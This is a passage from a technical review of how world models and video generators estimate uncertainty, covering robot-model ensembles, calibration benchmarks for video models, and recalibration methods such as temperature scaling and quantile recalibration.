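The formula averages the members' precisions ($1/\sigma_k^2$) instead of adding them, so five members that agree do not count as five independent measurements. The disagreement $d$ is the average squared distance of the members' means from $\bar\mu$.

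Infoprop then draws a prediction $\hat s$ from a random member, as the usual method does, and asks which true next state it probably corresponds to. The answer is a bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = \bar\mu + g\,(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance} = (1-g)\,v, \qquad g = \frac{v}{v+d}$$

The rollout continues with a point drawn at random from this curve. In the earlier gripper example, the members predicted positions of 10.0, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.3 cm, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. This gives $\bar\mu = 10.1$, $v = 0.09$, $d = 0.02$ and $g = 0.82$. If the random member's prediction is 10.6 cm, Infoprop draws the next position from a bell curve with mean 10.51 cm and standard deviation 0.13 cm.

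Over many such draws, $\hat s$ has variance $v + d$, so the next state has variance

$$g^2(v+d) + (1-g)\,v = g\,v + (1-g)\,v = v$$

Because the disagreement has dropped out, the spread of Infoprop's rollouts reflects only the predicted noise and is not meant to show how wrong the model is. To track the model's error, Infoprop adds up the entropy of the bell curves along the rollout, which measures how much information about the true path has been lost. It ends a rollout if the entropy at one step is above the 99th percentile of the entropy values on the training data, or if the running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile of those values.

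In tests on a simulated one-legged hopper, Frauenknecht and colleagues used Infoprop to produce rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the recorded data. Rollouts from two earlier methods stopped after at most 10 or 11 steps, and those from one of the methods had already spread widely by then. Policy training with Infoprop was unstable on a simulated humanoid, but probably for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rollouts.

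Infoprop needs members that are unbiased and do not underestimate the noise. The researchers support both assumptions with examples in which the rollouts showed no substantial bias and were slightly more random than the real process. A bias that all members share would not change $d$ or the entropy.

### Ranking in offline training

Uncertainty matters especially when a policy learns entirely inside a world model trained on fixed recordings, because no new data will correct the model. Researchers therefore often subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six such penalties. It reported both the rank correlation between each penalty and the model's true error and the linear correlation, which also depends on whether the penalty grows in proportion to the error.

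One test applied each model to recordings from other policies. Another trained policies inside the model without any penalty and selected the five whose predicted reward was most inflated. It then repeated these policies' imagined steps in the physics simulator, starting each step from the state the model had predicted. The table gives results for a penalty that combines the ensemble's disagreement with its predicted noise.

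| Simulated robot | Test data | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Other recordings | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| HalfCheetah | Exploiting policies | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Hopper | Other recordings | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Hopper | Exploiting policies | 0.79 | 0.55 |

On HalfCheetah, the ranking became less reliable for policies that exploited the model's errors, where a penalty matters most. On Hopper, its reliability stayed the same.

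Lu and colleagues also found that errors often came in spikes rather than building up steadily, and that the rollout could return to realistic states after a spike. The penalty detected these spikes better than it detected distance from the training data, which is useful because a model can be accurate in unfamiliar states.

A high linear correlation does not show that the penalty is the right size, because multiplying the penalty by ten changes neither correlation. The test also measured only the new error at each step, not the accumulated distance from the true path, because the simulator restarted from the model's predicted state each time.

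### A walking robot's world model

Singh examined both questions in November 2026, using the Robotic World Model developed by Li, Krause and Hutter. The model predicts 45 quantities for the ANYmal D robot, such as joint angles, speeds and torques, 50 times a second. A follow-up, RWM-U, has five output heads and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. It trains policies on two-second rollouts of 100 steps.

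Singh rebuilt the model, checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, and tested the trained network its developers released. The test used the ten simulated 20-second walks mentioned earlier, which provide 20 independent stretches.

Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between RWM-U's disagreement and its error was 0.90. Disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did at every prediction length of 8 steps or more. With the rollout and the step number held fixed, the correlation was still 0.42, so disagreement helps identify which predictions are bad.

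The stated uncertainty is far too small. The table gives the share of outcomes that fall within one stated standard deviation of the prediction, and the factor by which that standard deviation would have to grow for the share to reach the correct 68%.

| Steps predicted | Outcomes within one standard deviation | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 42 |

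Nobody recorded which data the released network was trained on, so the test may have included some of that data, and results on new data may be worse. For Singh's own networks, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on new ones.

The factor grows partly because of how the released evaluation code runs the ensemble. The code gives every head the average prediction, so the disagreement at step 100 reflects only one step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. If the errors follow a bell curve, 33% coverage means the spread is still about 2.3 times too small. During policy training, the released software instead follows one head for each imagined robot, a scheme Singh did not test.

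The heads also share a "trunk" that processes the robot's recent history and contains 89% of the parameters each head uses. Singh trained separate networks to measure how much this sharing reduces disagreement. When each member followed its own path, coverage on new episodes was 48% for three separate networks and 42% for five heads on a shared trunk. The separate networks also had more parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

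Neither explanation accounts for the shortfall one step ahead, where no error has accumulated. At that step, the released network's squared error was 174 times what its disagreement implied (95% interval 82 to 255). For five separate networks the ratio was still 2.6, though that figure comes from only four independent stretches. Some of this error could be noise, which disagreement isn't meant to include, but adding the noise that the heads predict would barely narrow the gap. Their predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error.

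### Why the predicted noise falls to zero

The tiny noise estimate results from the training loss, which has the same defect as the sampling loss that Lou and colleagues tried for their language-model reward model. The released code draws a random prediction $\mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and penalises its squared distance from the outcome $y$. Averaged over $z$, the penalty is

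$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma z - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + 2\sigma(\mu - y)\,\mathbb{E}[z] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The middle term vanishes because $\mathbb{E}[z] = 0$. If the outcomes themselves vary around a mean $m$ with variance $n$, averaging over them as well gives

$$(\mu - m)^2 + n + \sigma^2$$

The true noise $n$ is only a constant here, so the penalty is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, and training keeps reducing $\sigma$.

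To confirm this, Singh trained the same kind of head on artificial data whose noise varied 25-fold. With the released loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and did not follow the true noise. With the usual Gaussian loss, which the developers had included but not used, the average predicted noise was nearly correct. On the robot data, the Gaussian loss stopped the collapse, but the head predicted almost the same noise for every input.

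RWM-U's developers had read the low noise estimates as a sign that the robot's motion contains little randomness. The error does not directly affect their penalty, which uses only disagreement, but it would make a method that combines disagreement with predicted noise less reliable. For example, the variance $(1-g)\,v$ in Infoprop's formula cannot exceed the predicted noise $v$. If $v$ is close to zero, even large disagreement hardly changes the variance, so the entropy would no longer show when to stop.

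### Can rescaling repair the spread?

RWM-U's spread is too small by a factor that rises from 6.6 to 31 over the 100 steps used in training. If the factor were constant, developers could largely correct a penalty based on the spread by increasing its weight. Because the factor rises, a weight that is right for the first step is almost five times too small at the last.

Singh instead fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine of the ten episodes and tested them on the tenth. For the released network, this brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of the 68% expected from a bell curve at all six lengths tested. But at 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a bell curve. Large errors were too common for any single multiplier to match both bell-curve figures at that length.

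For networks that had not trained on the test episodes, pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right. But when Singh checked combinations of network, episode and prediction length separately, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 cases. In the pooled figure, intervals that were too wide in some cases had offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

Calibration also worsens with prediction length outside robotics. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) used a world model's predicted patient states to estimate the probability of medical outcomes. Calibration error generally grew with rollout length, even after a standard correction fitted on held-out data. The error was lowest when the model restarted from the patient's actual record at each step.

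### What good ranking is worth in practice

All of Singh's robot results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground. The reproduction trained no policies, but the later audit trained some and tested them in a separate physics model of the same robot.

Singh also tested whether disagreement can be used to decide when to stop trusting a rollout. Whenever a warning signal was high, the prediction was restarted from the recorded state. The signals were rescaled disagreement, a check of whether joint angles and speeds were consistent, and the average of the two. None did better than the same number of restarts at fixed intervals, possibly because fixed intervals prevent errors from building up, while a warning signal triggers a restart only after they have built up. A high rank correlation over whole rollouts is therefore not enough to make a signal a good alarm.

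Disagreement was more useful for comparing whole world models. Singh fine-tuned the released network on data from the physics model to produce 18 new versions. All 18 predicted better than the original at 1 and 8 steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Singh then ran the developers' walking policy inside each version and measured the disagreement between the heads. This disagreement ranked the versions by the quality of the policies trained in them much better than 8-step prediction error did. However, this was a secondary test on 19 related networks, and the study's main tests were inconclusive.

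An uncertainty penalty that is too large can also ruin training. Singh trained a new network on 6 million steps of simulated motion, and its heads disagreed more than the released network's. The penalty then outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each imagined episode after one step. Singh attributes part of this failure to mistakes in how the network was trained.

### Predictions that drift back to familiar states

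In all these examples, disagreement was too small but still tended to rise with the error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement can instead fall as the error grows. The paper studied the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a widely used design that compresses camera images into a code and predicts how the code will change. Dreamer, a method for training policies inside a world model, uses an RSSM.

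The researchers trained two versions of the RSSM on four simulated control tasks, which were swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged cheetah, hopping, and running with a walker. Each task had five training runs with different random seeds. For each run, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next code and used the networks' disagreement to choose ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states. From each state, they generated ten rollouts of 50 steps. To measure the prediction error, they carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the actual body positions with those decoded from the predicted codes.

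The position error grew over the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. It started high in those from unfamiliar states but soon fell to the same level, so someone who looked only at disagreement would conclude that the model's predictions had improved when they were getting worse.

According to Berger and colleagues, the model pulls its predictions towards codes that are common in the training data, which they call attractors. Suppose a robot falls into an unusual position, but nearly all the training data show it walking. The model may predict that the robot will soon be walking again. All five networks were trained on plenty of walking data, so their predictions of what happens next are similar, even though the real robot is still on the ground.

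This also makes the predicted reward too high. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, the RSSM systematically overestimated it, probably because the trained policy's most common states were also its successful ones. A probabilistic ensemble that predicts a running robot's joint angles and speeds directly also failed from unfamiliar states, where its rollouts became unstable, but its members' disagreement stayed high, so the failure was at least visible.

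The evidence for the pull is weaker than the evidence for the growing gap between error and disagreement. It comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the codes, and the researchers describe the pull as an observation rather than a definitive finding. Some of the fall in disagreement was to be expected, because they had selected the unfamiliar states for unusually high disagreement. The ensemble also measured disagreement about only the next step, so, like RWM-U's, it would have missed accumulated error even without attractors. But if attractors exist, letting each ensemble member follow its own path would not fully solve the problem, because all the paths could end in the same familiar region.

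A different kind of image-based model gave partly similar results. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for actions from a policy trained on the task and 0.03 for random actions. Predictions moved towards the training data and away from what happened, but they did not meet all the preset criteria for an attractor.

### Can a model keep track of its doubt?

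Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a measure that does not disappear when a rollout returns to familiar states. Their method applies to models whose code consists of categories. An ordinary model of this kind outputs a probability for each category. Theirs outputs an amount of evidence for each, and the total evidence $S$ determines the doubt:

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

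With $W = 2$, total evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, and total evidence of 2 gives 0.5. The model can strongly favour one category and still have high doubt if the total evidence is small. An extra term in the training loss pushes the evidence towards zero, so the evidence should stay high only for state-action pairs that occur in the training data.

The trust in each step is roughly one minus the doubt about that step, and the trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in its steps. If the doubt is 0.05 at every step, trust falls to about 0.46 after 15 steps. During policy training, a rollout with low trust counts for less, and the policy relies more on a separate estimate of future reward.

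In four different world models, the doubt tended to be higher in unfamiliar situations. In one test, the researchers opened a maze room that had been closed during training. A random view of the new room received a higher doubt than a random familiar view with a probability between 0.77 and 0.96, where chance is 0.5. The entropy of the unmodified models' predictions scored between 0.31 and 0.75 on the same measure. In another test, discarding the fifth of predicted steps with the lowest trust removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when using only the doubt at each step. Discarding the latest steps worked about as well overall, but trust also helped distinguish between predictions of the same length, which the step number cannot do.

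The product solves one of the problems in *Biased Dreams*, where disagreement in rollouts from unfamiliar states was high for a few steps and then fell. Trust can't rise again once it has dropped, so the early doubt would still lower trust in the rest of the rollout. But errors also grew in rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement was low from the start. If doubt is also low there, trust stays high. With a doubt of 0.011 at every step, just above the minimum of 0.01, trust is still 0.95 after 50 steps, however large the error has become.

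The method also does not remove the pull towards familiar codes. It changes how the model learns and makes uncertain predictions more random, but the added loss term does not move predictions towards the correct state. In the most relevant test by Wen and colleagues, random actions took the rollouts far from the training data, and the estimated uncertainty rose as it should. In *Biased Dreams*, the rollouts moved towards the training data, and the test does not show that the uncertainty would rise in that case.

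The scale of the doubt is also a problem. Wen and colleagues show that a range of evidence totals can fit the data equally well, in which case the added loss term determines the total. Changing the weight on that term could therefore change the doubt, so a doubt of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance of error.

Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how RSSMs learn their codes, and that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot fix the problem. Updating the model's code with each new camera image did help in their experiments. Next-step predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank.

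## Do video world models give outcomes the right probabilities?

Most video world models have no ensemble and output no uncertainty estimate. They generate a video from a first frame, a text prompt and random noise, and different noise gives a different video. The only sign of a model's uncertainty is how much these videos vary. If a model starts from a picture of a coin in the air and shows heads in 80 of 100 videos, it has in effect predicted heads with a probability of about 0.8. Researchers can check such a prediction by comparing how often each outcome appears with its correct probability. In two tests from August 2026, the two were usually far apart.

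### Nine scenes with known odds

In most scenes of CaliBench, the benchmark by Sadeghi and colleagues, the odds follow from symmetry or simple arithmetic. Two scenes show a Galton board, a triangle of pegs where a ball bounces left or right at each of ten rows and lands in one of 11 bins. The middle bin should get $\binom{10}{5}/2^{10}$, or 24.6%, of the balls. In other scenes, a ball reaches a fork, a person reaches a T-junction, a die rolls, someone draws a card, a lottery machine ejects one of 20 balls, and a roulette ball settles on red, black or green. The ninth scene is a double pendulum whose outer weight can end up on either side. Its odds are not obvious, so the researchers simulated it with tiny random changes to the starting angles and found that each side came up about half the time.

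The first frame does not reveal which way a ball will bounce, so all the uncertainty in these scenes is aleatoric. The test therefore measures whether a model gives the possible outcomes the right probabilities, but not how well it estimates its epistemic uncertainty.

Six models each generated 32 videos per scene, between three and five seconds long. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that takes images and text, read the outcome of each video three times, and the majority answer counted. Some videos have no readable outcome, for example because a second ball appears or a card shows both hearts and clubs. The share of readable videos is the scorability. The researchers measured calibration only on the readable ones, using the total variation distance between the observed shares $\hat p_i$ and the correct probabilities $p_i$:

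$$\text{TV} = \frac12 \sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|$$

This is the share of probability that would have to move to other outcomes to make the odds correct. If a die always shows the same face, that face has a share of 1 instead of 1/6, and each of the other five has 0 instead of 1/6:

$$\text{TV} = \frac12\left(\frac56 + 5 \times \frac16\right) = \frac56 \approx 0.83$$

Veo 3.1, a Google model, got exactly this result, with the same face in all 32 videos.

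As with the expected calibration error, even a perfect model would not score zero. The distance expected from chance alone is 0.16 for the die and 0.32 for the 20 lottery balls, so distances from different scenes are not directly comparable. The table leaves out results based on three or fewer readable videos. Its last column counts the models whose deviation was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

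| Scene | Expected by chance (32 videos) | Lowest distance | Highest distance | Significantly miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galton board, realistic | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 3 of 5 models |
| Galton board, animated | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 4 of 5 |
| Fork | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 2 of 6 |
| T-junction | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2 of 6 |
| Die | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 6 of 6 |
| Card suit | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 4 of 4 |
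| Lottery | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 4 of 6 |
| Roulette colour | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 3 of 6 |

Of the 44 testable combinations of scene and model, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The usual error was to show too few different outcomes. On the Galton boards, most models sent far too many balls to the middle. A model that sent every ball to the middle would have a distance of 0.75. Roulette was an exception, because five of the six models showed green too often. Green should come up once in 37 spins, but it came up in 6 of the 12 readable videos from Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super.

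No model got the probabilities right in every scene. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 split the balls evenly at the fork, but its lottery machine ejected a ball with the same number in all 25 readable videos. Accurate probabilities in one scene are therefore weak evidence that a model will get them right in another.

### How much could be measurement error?

With 32 videos of the die, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an error only if the distance is at least 0.26. For the Galton boards, the distance must be at least 0.49. A model could often pass the test even if 70% of the balls in its videos went left at a fork. The results for the 16 combinations without a significant deviation are therefore inconclusive, and some of those combinations are probably miscalibrated too.

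The reader model also makes mistakes. It agreed with a human on 152 of 162 videos (94%), and on 15 of 18 card videos. A few wrong labels could change a borderline result, but they cannot explain why the lottery always ejects the same ball.

Unreadable videos are a larger problem. No model produced more than three readable pendulum videos out of 32, mostly because the rods bent or broke, so the table omits the pendulum. If videos of some outcomes break more often than others, the shares among the readable ones are misleading. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore assigned the unreadable videos the outcomes most favorable to each model. The average scores improved a lot and the ranking of the models changed, but every model still did worse than a perfectly calibrated one would. They also generated one model's videos at a higher resolution and three models' videos at a different length, and neither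 change removed the errors.

### Does the sampling method sharpen the odds?

Part of the error may come from how companies run their models. Most video generators use classifier-free guidance, which pushes each video towards what the prompt and first frame make more likely. Stronger guidance makes videos follow the prompt better but reduces their variety. As a rough illustration, suppose guidance raised the odds to the power of its strength. At a strength of 6, a die face that is 1.5 times as likely as each of the others would become 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as likely, and its probability would rise from 23% to 69%.

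Sadeghi and colleagues varied the guidance strength for Cosmos3-Super on the die scene, with 32 videos at each of seven settings. Four of them are shown here.

| Guidance strength | Readable videos | Distance from fair odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

At the lowest setting, the distance was no larger than chance would produce with 21 readable videos. The researchers conclude that weaker guidance can close the gap entirely, but 21 videos are too few to establish this. Weakening the guidance this far also made a third of the videos unreadable. The experiment used one scene, and it covered only one model because the other five did not let users change the guidance strength. *PhysWeep* (2026), a test of whether video models produce the physics a user asks for, provides some outside support. It cites research according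 to which guidance makes a model's already likely outcomes even more likely.

The first frame also matters. It shows the die's 1 and 5 faces, and Cosmos3-Super favoured these two at a guidance strength of 3 or more. To test whether models can show the other faces at all, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt naming the face that should come up, and made five videos per face. SeeDance-2.0, from ByteDance, showed the requested face 63% of the time. It produced a 2 in only 3% of videos when not asked for one, but in three of five when asked, so it can show that face. HappyHorse-1.0 showed the requested face no more often than chance and never produced a 2, 3, 4 or 6, so its odds may be poor simply because it can't draw those faces.

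### A second test with more scenes

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including several of the same ones, with 50 videos per scene. In the 25 scenes with known odds, the average distance was 0.31. Perfect models with the same numbers of readable videos would have averaged 0.08. The reader model disagreed with clear human verdicts on 19% of the videos compared. If it misread the same share of all the videos, relabelling them would lower the distance by at most 0.19, to 0.12. Perfect models stayed below 0.09 in 99% of simulations, so reader error at that rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

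Another 25 scenes have a list of possible outcomes, such as how many pins a bowling ball knocks down, but no known odds. On average, each model showed between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes. Doubling the number of videos to 100 revealed more outcomes for three of the four models tested, but it hardly changed the distance in the scenes with known odds, since more samples give a better estimate of a model's odds but don't correct them.

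A useful world model should also change the probabilities it gives outcomes when the physical situation changes, and only then. Pu and colleagues found that adding a sign with suggestive text next to a Galton board shifted where the balls landed in the generated videos, although a sign has no effect on a falling ball. Tilting a pencil to the left before it fell shifted the outcomes too little.

The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Wan2.2, on sets of falling-pencil videos that had different shares of leftward falls. The table gives the share of readable videos in which the pencil fell left.

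| Leftward falls in training | Upright pencil (correct: 50%) | Pencil leaning left (correct: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |

Training shifted the odds for both pencils together. The mixture of training videos that corrected the odds for the leaning pencil also made the upright one fall left in almost every generated video. The model mainly learned how often pencils fall left overall, rather than how the odds depend on the tilt. The training videos came from a pool of only 200, so a larger and more varied set might work better.

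Prompts can also change how often each outcome appears. When the language model GPT-5.5 chose an outcome for each video and wrote it into the prompt, the distance rose for all four video models tested, because GPT-5.5's choices were far from the correct probabilities. When the researchers assigned outcomes in the correct proportions, the distance fell to between 0.11 and 0.18. But this requires knowing the probabilities in advance, which makes the world model's prediction unnecessary, and only 38% to 58% of the videos showed the requested outcome.

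### Confidence that a picture is right

Some researchers instead train a video model to output a confidence for each part of its picture. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, did this for models that predict what a robot arm's camera will see, given the arm's planned movements. Their method, C3, works on the compressed code from which the model produces its frames. A small added network reads the video model's internal features and predicts, for each number $\hat x$ in the code, the probability that it will be close to the true value $x^*$:

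$$q = P\big(|\hat x - x^*| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

In the most flexible version, the user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ when running the model. The network trains with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, on real recordings, where the true value is available. Working on the code takes much less computation than working on pixels, and C3 needs only one generated video. It then converts the confidences into a heatmap over the video. In one example, a carrot appears from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the heatmap marks that area as uncertain.

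Mei and colleagues tested C3 on two datasets of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID. On DROID, the expected calibration error was 0.07. They also recorded 50 new trajectories with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes from the training data: unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects, and items attached to the gripper. The calibration error rose only slightly, to about 0.10, even though the videos became visibly worse.

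These averages may overstate how well the method works. Most parts of a robot video barely change, and most of the errors were small, so many easy predictions could hide poor ones around the gripper. Confidence was also only weakly correlated with error, at −0.17 on Bridge and −0.15 on DROID for the flexible version. A version with a fixed tolerance reached −0.37. In a separate comparison, the variance between several sampled videos of the same scene had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, against −0.36 for C3's confidence. The signs differ because variance should rise with error and confidence should fall. The variance therefore ranked errors at least as well as C3's confidence, but it takes several times as much computation.

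C3's theoretical guarantee holds only for data like the training data, and only if training finds the best possible confidence network. The model conditions on a limited number of past frames, so C3 can stop marking an area as uncertain as the video continues. Disagreement in latent rollouts can fade similarly.

### Why calibrated confidence does not imply correct odds

C3's confidence is the probability that a generated picture matches what happens. CaliBench asks whether many generated pictures have the right mix of outcomes. A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model shows outcome $i$ with probability $m_i$, and the outcome really occurs with probability $p_i$. A generated video then shows the correct outcome with probability

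$$\sum_i m_i\, p_i$$

For a fair die, every $p_i$ is 1/6, so the sum is 1/6 whatever the model's odds are. A model that always shows a 1 and a model that shows all six faces equally often should both have a confidence of 0.17 in the face they show. Both would then be perfectly calibrated, but only the second model has the right odds.

When outcomes aren't equally likely, a model with the wrong odds can look better than one with the correct odds. Suppose a stack of blocks stays up 80% of the time and collapses 20% of the time. A model with the correct odds shows the right outcome in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a model that never shows a collapse is right in 80%. Choosing the model with the higher calibrated confidence would therefore favor the one that omits the risk of collapse. Planning that depends on how often the stack falls requires checking the model's odds directly.

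A video model can give outcomes the right probabilities and still have unreliable confidence estimates. If the true chance of a collapse is 20%, the model could show collapses in 20% of its videos while its confidence network rates every frame as almost certainly accurate.

### Vague instructions and missing knowledge

Sample variety has several causes, and an earlier method, S-QUBED, tries to separate two of them. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, start from the observation that "a cat doing something" leaves much more open than "a cat napping". A language model first writes ten more detailed versions of a prompt, and the video model makes ten videos from each. S-QUBED then converts the prompts and videos into embeddings and estimates the entropy of each group, which measures how spread out it is:

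$$\text{total} = \underbrace{h(Z \mid \ell)}_{\text{vague prompt}} + \underbrace{h(V \mid Z)}_{\text{lack of knowledge}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ is a detailed version of it, and $V$ is a video. Variety among the detailed prompts counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and variety among videos made from the same detailed prompt counts as epistemic uncertainty.

The sum is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video. It equals the entropy of the video alone only if the detailed prompt can be determined from the video. If a model produced the same cat video whatever the details, its videos would have no variety, but the sum would still be high.

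The CaliBench scenes reveal a more serious problem with the epistemic part. Even when a prompt describes a die roll in full detail, six outcomes are possible, so a perfect model's videos would vary. S-QUBED would count that variety as lack of knowledge. It would find almost no epistemic uncertainty in Veo 3.1, which always showed the same face. In the paper's opening example, a video model asked for "Jeff Einstein" shows Albert Einstein. If it did so every time, the low variety would also suggest little epistemic uncertainty, even though the person is wrong.

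In tests on an Nvidia model, Cosmos-Predict2, generated videos with higher total uncertainty tended to resemble the real video less. The relationship was significant at the 99% level on one dataset and fell just short of the 90% level on the other. The paper calls this calibration, but it measured a rank correlation, which doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are correct.

### Training the spread to grow

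Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, pretrain a model on videos with no record of the agent's actions, which leaves many futures possible. An ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an extra term in the training loss encourages the variance of the predictions to grow with that distance. After fine-tuning, the model outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated control tasks.

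Wan and colleagues call the result horizon-calibrated uncertainty. But better control does not show that the spread matches the error, and a spread that always grows with the horizon is sometimes wrong. If someone pushes a swing and walks away, its position is hard to predict after ten seconds, but after ten minutes it will almost certainly be hanging still.

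## Can unreliable estimates be recalibrated, and do the guarantees survive a change of policy?

Engineers can often correct a model's stated uncertainty by comparing it with held-out outcomes. The simplest method adjusts the uncertainty by a single number. Conformal prediction produces intervals that provably contain the true outcome at the stated rate. But both methods rely on new cases resembling the held-out ones, and a new policy produces different cases. Reweighting the held-out data can restore the guarantee, provided that the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one takes.

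### Correcting probabilities after training

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities. For a reward model, this gives

$$p = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{T}\right)$$

A score difference of 2.2 means a preference probability of 0.90 at $T = 1$ and 0.75 at $T = 2$. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best log score on held-out data.

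*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this one number corrected most of the overconfidence in image and text classifiers. For one network that sorts images into 100 categories, the expected calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with about 10,000 parameters instead raised the error to 25.5%, because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out images. The researchers suggest that the overconfidence arises late in training, when a network already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly but can still reduce its penalty by becoming more confident.

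For a reward model, temperature scaling does little to prevent overoptimisation. Dividing every reward by $T$ does not change which of several answers scores highest. When training uses a KL penalty, this division has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's weight by $T$. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so $T$ cancels out of the advantages.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposes a way to correct each quantile of a model's predictions for quantities such as positions. Let $R(p)$ be the share of held-out outcomes that fall below the model's stated $p$-quantile. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantile, then $R(0.95) = 0.80$, and the method relabels it as the 80% quantile. To get a true 95% quantile, the method looks for a higher stated level, perhaps 99.5%,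 below which 95% of outcomes fall. Unlike rescaling the spread, this method can also correct a constant bias.

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of a dropout network on all eight small datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. It helped Bayesian linear regression on six datasets and made it slightly worse on the other two. In a simulated grocery store, planning with the recalibrated demand forecasts earned 1.3% more than planning with a deep ensemble. Kuleshov and colleagues prove that the method produces calibrated forecasts given enough independent data from the same distribution, but they warn that a shift in the data can make the corrected quantiles worse.

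### Recalibration inside reinforcement learning

A policy that learns by acting causes such a shift itself. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by repeating the correction in each round. The agent acts, adds the new experience to its data, retrains its world model on one part of the data and refits $R$ on another, so the correction takes recent behaviour into account.

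They tested this on a version of PETS, the probabilistic ensemble of Chua and colleagues. On the simulated half-cheetah, the recalibrated version nearly reached the best achievable performance after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the original.

In an inventory task with sales data from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, recalibration reduced the sum of wasted goods and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units, or by 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. Without recalibration, the planner ordered too little. Recalibration cut stock-outs from 5.4% to 2.8% of units shipped but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%.

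A third set of experiments suggests that recalibration helps when the model's assumptions are wrong. The agent repeatedly chose one of several options, using a model that assumed a linear relationship between the situation and the reward. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data that met this assumption. On census data that did not, it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, about half of the possible 1,200.

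Malik and colleagues also prove that a world model correctly predicts a policy's average reward if it is calibrated on the states and actions of that same policy. For example, a robot might make half of its pushes on a block from the left, where 90% succeed, and half from the right, where 10% succeed. A model that predicts a 50% chance of success for every push is calibrated on these pushes, and it gets the robot's overall success rate right. But it gives a planner no reason to prefer the left. If the planner switches to pushing only from the right, the model still predicts 50%, but the true rate is 10%.

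### What a single correction cannot fix

Temperature scaling and quantile recalibration apply the same function to every prediction, so they can correct the scale of uncertainty estimates but not a wrong ranking.

A single factor also fails when errors differ between regions to which the model assigns the same uncertainty. For example, a gripper's world model might always predict a standard deviation of 1 cm, when the true figure is 0.5 cm in free motion, which makes up 90% of the data, and 3 cm in contact with an object. To bring overall coverage to 68%, the correction has to shrink the predicted 1 cm to about 0.57 cm. The new intervals contain 74% of outcomes in free motion but only 15% in contact. The correction therefore makes the estimate worse during contact, when a mistake could break something.

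Quantile recalibration can partly correct for heavy tails, which a single multiplier could not do for Singh's walking robot. It corrects each level separately, so it can match both 68% and 95% coverage. But it needs held-out outcomes in the tail, and 100 outcomes contain almost no information about a 99.9% quantile.

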